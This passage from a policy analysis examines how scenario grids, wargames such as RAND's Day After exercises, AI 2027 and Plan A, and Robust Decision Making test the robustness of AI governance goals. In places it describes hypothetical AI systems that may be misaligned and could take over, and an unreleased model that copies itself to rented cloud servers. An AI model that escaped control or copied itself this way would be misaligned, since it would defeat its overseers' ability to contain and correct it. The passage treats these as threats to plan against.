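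Players' roles influence the remedies they propose. People acting as a cabinet tend to ask for new government capabilities. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) used five exercises, interviews and published research to look for steps that actors outside government could take. They suggest, for example, that large customers, investors and insurers could make safety a condition of doing business with AI developers.

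### The Canadian government's five futures

On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives.

In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota explain that the organisers made five scenarios for 2030 from three uncertainties: how fast AI capabilities grow, how well people can control the systems, and how many developers are at the frontier and how far apart they are.

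| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | About as capable as in 2025 but easier to control | Promote adoption and strengthen cyberdefences |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced but below AGI, and mostly controllable | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | Cooperate internationally to reduce the risk of war |
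| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Cooperate internationally so that it serves humanity |
| Rogue ASI | One or more uncontrollable superintelligences | Cooperate internationally to prevent anyone from building them |

Like the general policies that Sarma and colleagues call robust, international cooperation means something different in each of the three rows where it appears. An arms-control treaty between two rivals would do little to restrain a country with the only superintelligence. In the last row, cooperation has to succeed before the scenario begins, so it is a way to make the scenario less likely rather than a response to it.

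Promoting AI adoption is a clearer case of a policy that helps in one future and can harm in another. Cass-Beggs and da Mota warn that countries could decline if they adopt AI too slowly and that people could gradually lose control of decisions if they adopt it too widely. The workshop's recommendations therefore include promoting reliable AI while finding areas, such as nuclear launch decisions, where governments may need to limit its use.

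The organisers chose the scenarios partly to draw attention to neglected dangers, so the set is weak evidence of which futures are likely. The exercise is better evidence that a government can discuss very different AI futures in a day and find policies that don't fit all of them.

### Games about AI races

RAND writes both turns of a Day After scenario beforehand. Players can regret their earlier advice, but they can't find out whether better advice would have prevented the events of the second turn. They also all sit on the same committee, so nobody plays a Chinese government that responds to what they do. Planners who want to test a rival's response need a game with opposing roles.

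Intelligence Rising is a longer-running game about possible AI futures, with race dynamics as a central subject. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw lessons from facilitators who oversaw 43 games in four years. They report that races between AI developers were destabilising, cooperation between countries was crucial for avoiding catastrophe, the interests of companies and nations were hard to reconcile, and AI capabilities could change very quickly.

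These lessons support including races in any assessment of a pause or a national project, as Lifland does when he asks how China would respond to an American pause. They don't show how likely a real race is, because the rules of a game affect how quickly AI improves and what a player gains from being first. Different rules could produce fewer races. Gruetzemacher and colleagues present the lessons as observations about a simulated environment. Planners can use such games to collect players' reasons for refusing a deal, then ask people who know the real governments whether those reasons apply.

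The AI Futures Project also runs a tabletop exercise in which participants follow the incentives and goals of their assigned roles. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* says this makes the stories more realistic, because someone is always looking for a way around the plan. A reader objected that national leaders often act out of ego or whim. A game can include some of that, since players also get angry and proud, but their reactions aren't good evidence of how a president would react.

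### Following one path in detail

The AI Futures Project drew on wargames, trends and expert comments to write *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it automates its own research. At a decisive point, an AI called Agent-4 has made OpenBrain's research 50 times faster, but the company can't tell whether Agent-4 is aligned. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. OpenBrain can keep using Agent-4 and risk losing control of it, or shut it down and risk losing the lead.

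The AI Futures Project uses this story to test a proposal to make AI companies liable for the harm their systems cause. Such a law might have prevented some risky products earlier, but if Agent-4 takes over, there may be no court left to award damages. The law also won't persuade OpenBrain to stop if the company fears China more than a lawsuit.

Advocates of liability can fairly reply that they are mainly concerned with misuse, after which courts would still exist. The scenario doesn't refute liability as a response to misuse. It does show that liability is insufficient in one plausible future, which is enough to disprove a claim that it would work in all of them. A single scenario in which liability succeeded would not be enough to prove that claim.

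For small measures, the AI Futures Project suggests looking for a scenario in which the measure changes the outcome, then asking how likely that scenario is and how much the writer had to change the main story to reach it. This is a good way to check how much a measure could matter, because one that matters only after several coincidences probably deserves a low weight.

Writing a detailed story can also improve a plan. When members of the project drafted a scenario in which the United States and China agreed to pause, they realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. They revised the story to include an earlier crash programme to develop it. A planner scoring "US–China pause" in a grid could have rated it highly without noticing that the technology was missing.

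### What Plan A assumes

The scenario with the pause became *AI 2040*, usually called Plan A, which AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The group describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction, but thinks it is plausible enough to aim for. In the story, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligent AI from 2030 to 2040.

Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the main assumptions in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*:

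- The United States makes only good decisions, while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart it when they have an incentive to do so.
- China agrees to joint regulation, partly because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie.
- The two countries find 98.5% of existing AI chips, move them to licensed data centres and inspect each other's sites, using monitoring technology that would take one to two years to develop.
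- In the mid-2030s, they pause at AI about as capable as the most brilliant people, keep it in secure data centres, and use it to work on alignment.
- A secret project using the remaining 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to become dangerous.

The last two assumptions are connected because a secret project limits how long the pause can safely last. The estimate is sensitive to small errors in the search for chips. If inspectors find 97% of the chips instead of 98.5%, the secret project has twice as many.

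Plan A also requires developers to publish their research methods. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, this covers the data centres that train the most advanced models, while those serving customers stay private. The scenario's detail helps critics find gaps in the plan. In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release, and governments disagree about whether to ban it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan provides no procedure for settling such disputes. Without one, a treaty could fail even if every chip were accounted for.

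### How well Plan A carries over to other futures

The AI Futures Project accepts that its best guess about the future may still be unlikely and that good policies should also work in many other plausible worlds. It says this is partly why it writes several scenarios with different starting conditions and branches. Alongside Plan A, it describes four alternatives, which Timewell's *What Is AI 2040?* summarises as follows:

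- **Plan B:** sabotage China's AI programme and spend the resulting lead on safety.
- **Plan C:** have the leading laboratory spend part of its lead on safety.
- **Plan D:** keep racing at full speed.
- **Plan S:** stop frontier development indefinitely.

These are mostly different choices, so comparing them doesn't test Plan A under different conditions. A planner would still need to ask what happens to Plan A if alignment is easier or harder than expected, or if AI progress slows by itself.

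Plan A is fairly robust to moderate mistakes about alignment. Its safety in the 2030s depends mainly on containing and monitoring AI systems, so it can work even if they aren't fully aligned. But Alexander thinks the treaty might collapse, or the secret project might catch up, if alignment work took many decades. Plan A therefore suits worlds where alignment takes longer than a race would allow but not longer than the treaty can last.

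Slow progress is a harder case to judge. Alexander writes that if AI is on course to produce only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and the choice hardly matters. Readers of Astral Codex Ten replied that unnecessary restrictions would delay useful inventions, and one wished for an explanation of how the plan should change if progress stalled. Another asked whether Plan A would set a ceiling on capabilities or slow all progress. A ceiling would restrict little if AI never reached it, but the inspections, the relocated chips and the governments' new powers would still be burdens.

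One reader quoted a passage from *AI as Normal Technology* that explains why compromise is difficult. The paper predicts that AI will spread gradually, like earlier technologies, and argues that transparency helps whether or not superintelligence is near. Restricting access to powerful AI might help contain a superintelligence, but in a more ordinary future it would concentrate power in fewer companies. Wider access would spread power among more companies but might make a superintelligence harder to contain. On this view, Plan A's research transparency is more robust than its control over chips.

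Another reader said that Plan A left out an important political possibility, that the US government might take over the AI companies. Barnett and Scher made this a main branch in their tree of government responses. Plan A could reasonably exclude it from a story about good American decisions, but officials who adopt the plan would still need to know what to do if a later president preferred nationalisation.

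### Why detail can mislead

People tend to think an event is more likely when they can easily imagine it, an effect psychologists call the simulation heuristic. A detailed scenario can therefore seem more believable than a vague one, although every added detail makes the whole story less likely. If a story has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of following from the last, the chance that all ten happen is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

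This is a serious objection to treating one path as a forecast, but a policy may not depend on every step in the path. If a goal depends on only three of those steps, the chance that all three happen is about 73%. Research on how to verify treaties could be valuable in many stories that share nothing else with Plan A. Authors can mark the steps that each recommendation depends on and write a short alternative for each step, such as a story in which China signs the deal and withdraws three years later.

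Written scenarios can also provide a baseline for measuring a policy's effect. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from Britain's Government Office for Science, combines six uncertainties into five contrasting stories and deliberately leaves out any intervention by the British government. Officials can then add a proposal to each story and see what changes. In Plan A, the policies are already part of the plot, so it is harder to tell which improvements come from the treaty and which from the assumption of wise American leaders.

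### How much a game can prove

The choice of players limits what anyone can infer from a game. RAND invited officials from agencies concerned with AI or national security, people who had shown an interest in AI, and others whom they or RAND's experts recommended. These people may take AGI more seriously than the officials who would have to deal with a real crisis. In the Robot Insurgency runs, only 17 of the 50 players had worked in government, and 11 of those 17 were in the fourth group. Still, that group and the three groups made up mostly of analysts shared several central concerns, which suggests those concerns weren't limited to one profession.

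The organisers' assumptions also affect the results. Smith and colleagues chose to emphasise loss of control and told players in the second turn that AI agents were responsible, so it is unsurprising that players then wanted experts who could analyse AI. Notetakers recorded capabilities that a discussion implied as well as those that players requested, so some findings depend on the analysts' interpretation. Players had no budget, so their requests don't show what they would give up.

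Four runs are also a small sample. People in the same discussion influence each other, so the rundon't amount to 50 independent observations. If 80% of similar groups would ask for a channel to China, the chance that four randomly chosen groups would all do so is 41%. Agreement in every run therefore doesn't rule out a substantial minority of groups that would behave differently. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs, so the runs weren't exact repeats.

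The most important limitation for testing policy is that none of RAND's published results compares groups that had a policy with otherwise similar groups that didn't. Players say a faster way to identify the attacker would have helped, but they might have used the extra certainty to escalate sooner. Smith and colleagues suggest running the scenario again with better attribution or stronger infrastructure, which would be an improvement, especially if they assigned groups at random.

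Such a test is feasible. Suppose 70% of groups recommend military mobilisation without the new capability and 30% do so with it. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 21 groups with the capability and 21 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is 42 runs of one scenario, fewer than the 52 runs RAND had completed across nine scenarios by October 2025. The experiment would show how a policy changes players' advice, but not whether that advice would work in a real crisis.

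### Goals tested in more than one kind of future

Many of the same goals appear in several exercises, but players usually asked for them without having a chance to use them.

| Goal | Where it came up | What the exercises add |
|---|---|---|
| Independent ability to assess AI | Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots and the European exercises | Players wanted it in very different crises but didn't have it |
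| Stronger infrastructure defences | Robot Insurgency and the European exercises | Players judged it useful whoever the attacker was |
| Pressure on one AI developer | Both turns of the European exercises | It couldn't contain the problem after an open-weight release |
| Cooperation with China | Robot Insurgency and Two Moonshots | Every group wanted it against a rogue AI, but players disagreed about it during a race |
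| Wider use of AI | The CIGI workshop | It suited a stall but needed limits as AI took over more decisions |

Pressuring a developer came closest to being properly tested in two futures, because officials first had that option and then faced a change that weakened it. Infrastructure defences passed a weaker test, because players compared several possible attackers but didn't see whether the defences held. The other rows are mainly useful for deciding what to test next.

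RAND's games vary the type of crisis much more than the date. A game that is always set within the next 18 months can't show whether a goal is robust across timelines. To test that, RAND could set the same rogue AI crisis in 2035, after a decade in which governments had built new institutions and companies had put AI into far more of the world's infrastructure.

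## What the axes leave out and how they decide which goals look robust

A grid can show a goal's robustness only across the uncertainties that planners chose as axes, just as RAND's near-term games can't test a goal on long timelines. Different axes can make a different goal look most robust, even with the same scores.

The discussion of decision rules used an invented score table with two axes, timelines and alignment difficulty. Evaluation capacity ranked first under minimax regret, which picks the goal whose largest shortfall from the best available goal is smallest. Suppose a planner instead uses only one axis and averages the scores over the other, treating its two values as equally likely. The table gives each goal's largest regret.

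| Axes in the grid | Pause readiness | Cooperative regulation | Evaluation capacity | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 40 | 25 | Evaluation capacity |
| Timelines only | 32.5 | 12.5 | 20 | Cooperative regulation |
| Alignment difficulty only | 37.5 | 17.5 | 15 | Evaluation capacity |

Cooperative regulation ranks first in the timelines-only grid because averaging hides its worst result. It scores 10 in the short-hard cell and 50 in the short-easy cell. The average is 30, so it seems to trail the best goal on short timelines by only 12.5 points. In the full grid, it trails the best goal in the short-hard cell by 40 points.

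Planners may assume one value for a missing axis, and forget they have done so, rather than average over it. Someone who includes only the timelines axis but assumes alignment is hard would choose pause readiness, with a largest regret of 5. Someone who assumes alignment is easy would choose cooperative regulation, also with a largest regret of 5. Any of the three goals can therefore rank first without any change to the scores.

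Ranking by expected value avoids part of this problem. If the four cells are equally likely, cooperative regulation has the highest average whichever axis the planner draws. But this works only if the planner averages over the missing axis. If the planner instead assumes hard alignment throughout, pause readiness averages 55 and cooperative regulation 37.5.

A goal can also look robust because the axes have little effect on it. Monitoring for new diseases, for example, may be about equally useful whether timelines are short or long and whether alignment is easy or hard, so it would score about the same in all four cells. But its value depends mostly on whether someone uses AI to design a virus, which the grid doesn't include, so passing in all four cells would be little better evidence of robustness than passing in one.

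### Political will and warning incidents

Britain's pandemic planning shows how a missing dimension can undermine preparations for the right kind of crisis. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that an influenza pandemic topped the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020. But the preparations did not allow for asymptomatic spread, a defining feature of COVID-19. A plan that relies on isolating the sick works much less well when many infectious people don't know they are infected.

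Two futures with short timelines and hard alignment can still differ in political will, which the usual grid leaves out. Governments might enforce a pause in one and ignore it in the other. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) orders five plans by how much political will they require.

| Plan | Who acts | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | Spend about ten years on safety work and a slow, controlled takeoff |
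| B | The US government | Secure one to three years of lead time for safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | Use its lead of two to nine months for safety work |
| D | A small team in a company with little interest in the problem | Reduce risk with limited computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Try to increase political will |

Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, and recommended working mainly on Plans C and D. In those situations, AI companies' staff and leaders matter most, so a monitoring tool that a small team can install itself may be worth more than research on verifying treaties. Under Plan A, the treaty research could easily be worth more. (*AI 2040* also has lettered plans, and *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* counts Greenblatt among the people behind it. The letters there label choices, whereas his 2025 plans also describe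 how much support safety work has.)

Political will can also change the invented comparison. The next table replaces alignment difficulty with political will and uses new scores, but each goal keeps the same average for short timelines and the same average for long timelines.

| | Short, strong will | Short, weak will | Long, strong will | Long, weak will | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
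| **Pause readiness** | 75 | 10 | 80 | 15 | 45 |
| **Cooperative regulation** | 50 | 10 | 100 | 60 | 25 |
| **Evaluation capacity** | 50 | 35 | 70 | 50 | 30 |

Cooperative regulation now wins under minimax regret, by 25 to 30. Under maximin, which picks the goal with the highest minimum score, evaluation capacity replaces pause readiness as the winner, because preparing for a pause achieves little if no government will order one.

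People can also change political will, so it isn't a fixed axis for everyone. If the difference between Greenblatt's risk estimates for Plan E and Plan A came entirely from political will, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would cut the overall risk by 0.68 points. If Plan E had a 15% chance, a technical project that helped only there would have to cut the risk under that plan by about 4.5 points to match that. This comparison probably overstates the value of campaigning for political will. Governments may be most willing to cooperate in worlds where the danger is easy to see, and those worlds might be safer anyway. Moving from almost no effort under Plan E to a working international agreement under Plan A is also a much bigger step than moving from Plan D to Plan C.

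Political will may depend on whether a visible accident happens before a catastrophe. Mengesha and colleagues cite Chatham House research on the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19. In all three cases, people built response networks during the crisis instead of beforehand. An emergency AI law drafted in advance could pass within days of a frightening incident but might never reach a vote without one.

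*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a 2026 project proposal, argues that broad preparation is most useful when opportunities to change policy open suddenly and close quickly. If officials can see a long opportunity coming, they can wait and respond to it. A strategist who expects no warning should rank the emergency law below measures that need no new political support, such as safety checks that an existing agency can already order.

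People also have to interpret the warning correctly. In RAND's Robot Insurgency game, players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. An axis that records only whether a warning incident occurs would leave out this difference, so planners should also specify whether officials can tell what caused the incident.

### Attack, defence and abuse of power

The balance between attack and defence is how easily people with advanced AI can cause damage compared with how easily others can prevent it. It affects whether governments should help defenders use powerful models or restrict access to those models. Suppose AI helps a hospital network secure all but ten of its 1,000 computers. This helps a great deal if each breach stays on one machine, but much less if an attacker can spread from any of the ten to all the rest.

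A grid based on AI capability would put two of the 2030 scenarios from GO-Science, Britain's Government Office for Science, in the same cell, because Slow Burn and Open Frontier both have the lowest capability score. But in Slow Burn, defences generally keep pace with attacks, whereas in Open Frontier attackers are generally ahead and malicious use is widespread. Restrictions on open-weight models would probably do much more good in Open Frontier. The two scenarios don't isolate the effect of the attack–defence balance, however, because open-weight models are also more competitive in Open Frontier.

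Misuse and concentration of power remain dangers in the easy-alignment row, where the usual grid can look safest. They can also change the value of emergency powers over AI. A government that can shut down any data centre within an hour has a valuable defence against a rogue system, but a leader planning a coup could use that power against opponents. A planner who scores the shutdown power only by alignment difficulty would miss this risk.

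In a trial of emergency planning for AI, Mengesha and colleagues include power concentration as one of four threats, along with loss of control and AI-enabled biological and cyber attacks. For power concentration, they vary whether someone intends the outcome, whether that person is authorized to use the AI for this purpose, and whether the AI acts without human approval. Their early ratings suggest that existing institutions could improvise part of the response to biological and cyber attacks, but much less of the response to loss of control or power concentration.

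In one of their power-concentration scenarios, they rated none of the government capabilities as indispensable. They suggest that their list may be missing a capability or that the problem may not call for an emergency response. The second explanation is plausible, because independent courts and limits on executive power can restrain a government that abuses AI only if they exist before the abuse begins. Their method also assumes a generally competent government that is trying to help. If the government is the danger, giving it more capabilities could make the outcome worse.

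### Use, release and finance

An employment ministry that plans around the date when AI gains a capability can expand income support years too early, because businesses may be slow to use the new AI. GO-Science generally assumes that more capable AI will be more widely adopted, but concedes that restricted access, the law or organisational habits could keep adoption low.

AI displaces few workers in Slow Burn but a considerable number in Open Frontier, although both have the same capability score. A planner who used Slow Burn to represent all futures with slow progress would therefore make the opposite mistake and undervalue income support. AI can also be widely adopted without causing many job losses, because it can help workers instead of replacing them. GO-Science treated adoption and job losses as one uncertainty in its 2023 scenarios and separated them in 2026 after reviewers commented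 on it.

The axes also leave out how long companies use models internally before releasing them. Mengesha and colleagues imagine an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud computers, and ask who would detect it, which agency would be in charge and what legal powers officials would need to stop it. A law that requires tests only before public release wouldn't apply to this model. If companies use their models internally for six months before release and takeoff lasts six months, takeoff could finish before a regulator tests the model that started it. In that scenario, the right to inspect models inside companies ranks above pre-release testing. If companies release models within days, the two rules may have almost the same effect.

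A collapse of AI financing is easy to mistake for ordinary long timelines. Shares linked to AI fell sharply in autumn 2026. A longer slump could make investors and lenders unwilling to pay for new data centres, though falling share prices don't by themselves stop construction.

A market downturn might slow AI progress, but people wouldn't necessarily use the extra years well. In Slow Burn, a market correction in 2028 destroys many start-ups, though large technology companies are resilient, and investment cutbacks limit safety research. A strategy that relies on companies' own safety teams would do worse there than in a future where AI takes equally long because the technical problems are hard. A publicly funded testing centre would be more useful, as long as the government didn't cut its budget in the same downturn.

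The cause of the collapse also matters. In Open Frontier, the value of leading developers falls because businesses switch to cheaper open-weight models, and many companies compete. An agreement among a few leading developers would then cover much less of the industry. The autumn falls are not enough evidence to make a financing collapse the main forecast, but they are a good reason to test any goal that depends on AI companies being well-funded.

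### The dispute over two axes

Planners can't draw all these dimensions at once, so the two-by-two matrix remains attractive. *The current state of scenario development* (2007) says consultants and organisations had latched onto the matrix as the default for all their scenario work, though the paper also calls the technique very good.

Planners usually choose as the matrix's axes the two forces that are most important and uncertain for the topic as a whole, which may not be the two that determine whether a particular policy works. For example, timelines may be the biggest uncertainty about AI, while the success of an emergency law depends mainly on whether the legislature will pass it. Futuribles' *Scenario Building* says planners often use the matrix to test policy because it "ensures that policy direction is robust within a range of environments", but "ensures" is too strong.

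Planners also disagree about what the matrix is. *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method* (Ramirez and Wilkinson, 2014) compares two interpretations that scenario planners use, one treating the matrix as a grid and the other as a set of frames, and argues that the method is harder than it appears to newcomers. The difference could be important for policy testing. A missing future is a serious error if the four cells are meant to cover the possibilities. It matters less if they are four ways of looking at a decision, but then success in all four is also weaker evidence that a policy will work.

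The best defence of the matrix is that it helps people talk to each other. A mixed group can build one quickly and remember its four contrasting stories afterwards. Robert Lempert, a RAND researcher, accepts part of this defence. In his 2017 talk *Scenarios Emergent!*, he said scenarios can widen the range of futures and options people consider and reduce their overconfidence.

He also described an experiment by Gong and colleagues in which participants managed an imaginary fishery with software that showed them either scenarios or forecasts. Those who saw scenarios paid more attention to bad cases and chose robust strategies more often, although only 5% of the available options were robust to the worst cases. This result supports showing decision-makers several futures, but it doesn't show that two axes are a good way to choose those futures.

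Lempert criticises scenarios that experts choose by judgement, however many axes they use. The experts may be biased or inconsistent, and the scenarios may have little to do with the decision. He also warns of an "illusion of communication". For instance, a group might agree that a law works in the "hard alignment" cell while one member imagines systems that researchers can contain and another imagines systems that nobody can contain.

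Adding more axes doesn't remove the need for judgement. GO-Science's original five axes gave 32 combinations. Its team eliminated the implausible or incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. Those five may work well for a general discussion, but a particular policy could still do worst in one of the eight that the experts didn't choose.

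### Robust Decision Making and scenario discovery

Robust Decision Making reverses the usual order. Planners begin with a policy, look for futures in which it fails, and use the causes of failure as axes. An early account is RAND's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a 2003 study that used global environmental sustainability as its example. In the version Lempert describes, planners work through five steps:

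1. They agree on their aims, the policies they are considering and the uncertainties that might matter.
2. Analysts use a computer model to test each policy in hundreds or thousands of futures.
3. An algorithm searches for the few conditions that best separate the failures from the successes.
4. Planners compare what each policy costs with how often and how badly it fails.
5. They revise the policies, add new futures and repeat the process.

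The third step is scenario discovery. One common algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method, starts with the full range of every uncertainty. It then repeatedly trims a thin slice containing few failures from one end of one range, until failures make up most of the remaining cases. The result is a short rule, such as "the policy fails when rainfall is below this level and demand is above that one".

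Suppose analysts test an emergency pause law in 1,000 simulated futures, half with short timelines and half with long ones. It fails in 210 of the short-timeline futures and 190 of the long-timeline ones, so it looks almost equally good in both columns of a timelines grid. The algorithm then finds that the law fails in 270 of the 300 futures with no clear warning incident and a rival less than six months behind.

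That rule has a *density* of 90%, the share of matching futures that are failures (270 of 300). Its *coverage* is 67.5%, the share of all failures it captures (270 of 400). If analysts add the condition that the legislature is divided, the rule might match only 200 futures, 190 of them failures. Density would rise to 95%, but coverage would fall to 47.5%. Analysts also want the rule to be easy to interpret, which usually means few conditions. The software offers several versions, and planners choose the one most useful for their decision.

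In this example, the natural axes are warning incidents and the size of the lead, while timelines hardly matter. But those axes suit only this law. Two goals can fail for different reasons, so analysts comparing them should search for the conditions that make one better than the other.

RAND's study of terrorism insurance used a comparison of this kind. Lempert and colleagues used the two uncertainties that mattered most as the axes of a chart, on which the official estimate was a single point. They also found the threshold that mattered for one of these uncertainties, which was a large attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, about twice those of 11 September 2001.

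The water agency in Southern California would have had trouble finding its plan's weakness with two axes. Only three of six uncertainties mattered, and costs became high only when precipitation fell by at least 10%, the amount reaching groundwater fell by at least 3%, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected, all at the same time. A planner who used any two of these as axes and assumed a normal value for the third would have missed the problem.

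The method can also handle political uncertainty. For a study of the Colorado River, the US Bureau of Reclamation ran its river models in more than 24,000 futures, which varied in climate, demand and how politicians would respond to a crisis. Lempert reports that analysts then mapped which expectations about the future favoured keeping only current management and which suggested that transformative policies might be needed. AI planners could treat political will similarly, by testing a pause law under every level of enforcement from none to complete.

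### How far the method has reached advanced AI

People have proposed using these methods for AI governance for some time, including in the earlier essay *Rebooting AI Governance*. But *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* reported no known computational work of this kind in the field, either completed or under way.

The closest attempt is the emergency planning trial by Mengesha and colleagues, which borrows principles from Robust Decision Making but uses no simulation or scenario discovery. They assembled 28 scenarios across their four kinds of threat, using three two-valued axes for each kind. They then listed 65 government capabilities, such as containing AI systems already in use. They asked whether each capability was relevant to a scenario, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. They also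 rated its effectiveness and the harm it might do to others.

Only 13 of the 65 capabilities have been rated so far, each at most twice. Rating all 65 in all 28 scenarios would take 1,820 assessments from each rater, with up to five judgements in each. The results are meant to illustrate the method, and the specific ranking is tentative.

Mengesha and colleagues found that mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries were the leading capabilities under nearly every decision rule they tried. They suggest that, if a full study confirmed this, a government could start on both before deciding how much risk to accept. But the rules agree partly because four of the five all require a capability to be at least moderately effective and differ only in the other conditions they add.

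The fifth rule counts a capability only if it changes the course of the crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions counts in 4% of scenarios, while containing deployed AI counts in 32%, the highest share of any capability. Coordination therefore looks more robust if a government wants a capability that usually helps, but containment looks better if it wants one that can stop a disaster.

Mengesha and colleagues are unusually open about how their choices affect the results. They say a different team would draw up different scenarios, and that leaving the scenarios unweighted is also a choice, because each type of scenario then counts according to how often it appears. They want to avoid the problem with an American planning exercise in which 12 of 15 national scenarios concerned terrorism, so that a capability useful only against terrorists could pass in up to 80% of cases.

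Their set of scenarios is biased towards severe cases because they chose the more severe scenario when several fitted the same combination of axes. They found that every scenario could occur in at least two of GO-Science's five futures, but most are closer to Take-Off, in which AI surpasses experts at nearly everything, than to Slow Burn. A government that expects slow progress should therefore be cautious about using their ranking.

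To carry out the full method, analysts would need a model that connects AI policies to outcomes. The river managers already had models of their system, whereas AI strategists disagree about the main causes of a catastrophe. Scenario discovery can't resolve that disagreement, because the algorithm can choose axes only from variables already in the model. Using several models with different assumptions would help. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, recommends this sort of pluralism for policy analysis in general.

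Analysts could start with a narrower question that they can answer using existing models. For instance, they could use a timelines model to find the conditions under which a 60-day waiting period delays superintelligence by less than three months. This could show whether takeoff speed or the gap between old and new AI models is the better axis for judging the policy, but it wouldn't show how much the policy reduces risk.

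Planners without a model can look for failures by hand. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions that Google's April 2025 safety plan depends on and argues that the plan fails if any of them is false. If the conditions were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance of all eight being true would be only 43%. Some conditions can be met in more than one way, which makes the plan safer. Each of the others is a candidate for an axis, especially if people disagree about it and a different plan would work if it were false.

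Lempert recommends Robust Decision Making when uncertainty is deep, the system is complex and planners have many ways to hedge. A government deciding whether to build an international system for pausing AI has much more reason to do a full Robust Decision Making analysis than a small charity choosing between two grants, which may learn enough from a list of failure conditions and a simple grid.

### A test for published grids

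Readers can check a published claim that a goal is robust by making three changes to the grid it is based on. In the invented score table, evaluation capacity was the most robust goal under minimax regret.

Analysts can test whether a goal is robust by replacing one axis with an omitted dimension that could affect how the goal works, then scoring the goals again. When political will replaced alignment difficulty, cooperative regulation scored highest, so the original verdict did not hold.

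Splitting a level divides a cell by something the cell leaves open. For example, the cell for short timelines and hard alignment might contain two equally likely futures, one with a clear warning incident and one without.

| | Original score | With a warning | Without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pause readiness** | 50 | 80 | 20 |
| **Cooperative regulation** | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| **Evaluation capacity** | 30 | 35 | 25 |

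The largest regret across all five cells is then 45 for evaluation capacity, 60 for pause readiness and 65 for cooperative regulation, so evaluation capacity still ranks first. With the other figures unchanged and pause readiness still averaging 50, pause readiness would rank first only if it scored above 95 after a warning.

Another check is to add a realistic goal that does very well in one cell. Adding long-run alignment research to the original table made cooperative regulation the winner, so the verdict failed this check too.

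A critic who tries enough changes can overturn almost any ranking, so it is fairer to choose the changes before calculating the results and to explain why each one is plausible. In the grid with political will, cooperative regulation also beats evaluation capacity by only 5 points, which is a weak reason to prefer it when the scores are rough guesses. Still, any claim that evaluation capacity is robust now has to specify the pair of axes and the list of goals for which it holds.

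## Turning the result into a portfolio with points for revision

A single policy goal is enough if it performs acceptably in every cell of the scenario matrix. If different goals are best in different cells, planners can divide their money among several. If planners expect to learn more before the critical period, they can begin with a step that keeps later choices open, even if it isn't the best choice on today's evidence.

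### When a mix works

In the invented score table, evaluation capacity does acceptably in every scenario, while cooperative regulation and pause readiness each do badly in at least one. Suppose a government spends 60% of its budget on cooperative regulation and 40% on pause readiness, and their benefits add up. How well this split performs depends on how much benefit each goal yields with only part of the budget.

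| | Short, easy | Short, hard | Long, easy | Long, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Evaluation capacity alone** | 55 | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| **Mix, benefits proportional to funding** | 44 | 26 | 71 | 63 |
| **Mix, diminishing returns** | 61 | 39 | 96 | 88 |
| **Mix, increasing returns** | 24 | 12 | 40 | 33 |

(The third row assumes that benefits grow with the square root of funding, and the last that they grow with its square.)

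With proportional benefits, the two specialised goals together are about as robust as the generalist. The mix is better in every cell with diminishing returns, but worse in every cell with increasing returns. The latter case is the main objection to spreading effort, because each future gets a project too small to help. A monitoring system that covers 40% of data centres, for example, may achieve much less than 40% of the benefit because developers can move to the others. Planners should therefore estimate the smallest useful version of each goal before dividing the budget. A small foundation may do best funding one goal properly, while a government can often afford several.

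### Ord's case for broad timelines

Toby Ord applies similar reasoning to arrival dates in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026). He argues that people should plan for a wide range of dates instead of choosing between short and long timelines. Informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, and many of them give wide ranges themselves.

Ord's main example is Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AI soon. At the time, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, but he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2050. Ord reads this forecast as giving a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% later still. Someone who prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of having the wrong plan.

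Forecasts moved again soon afterwards. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls that he recorded a video on why many experts' timelines had lengthened, and that opinion shifted back before he published it. An organisation that rebuilt its whole programme after each shift would finish very little.

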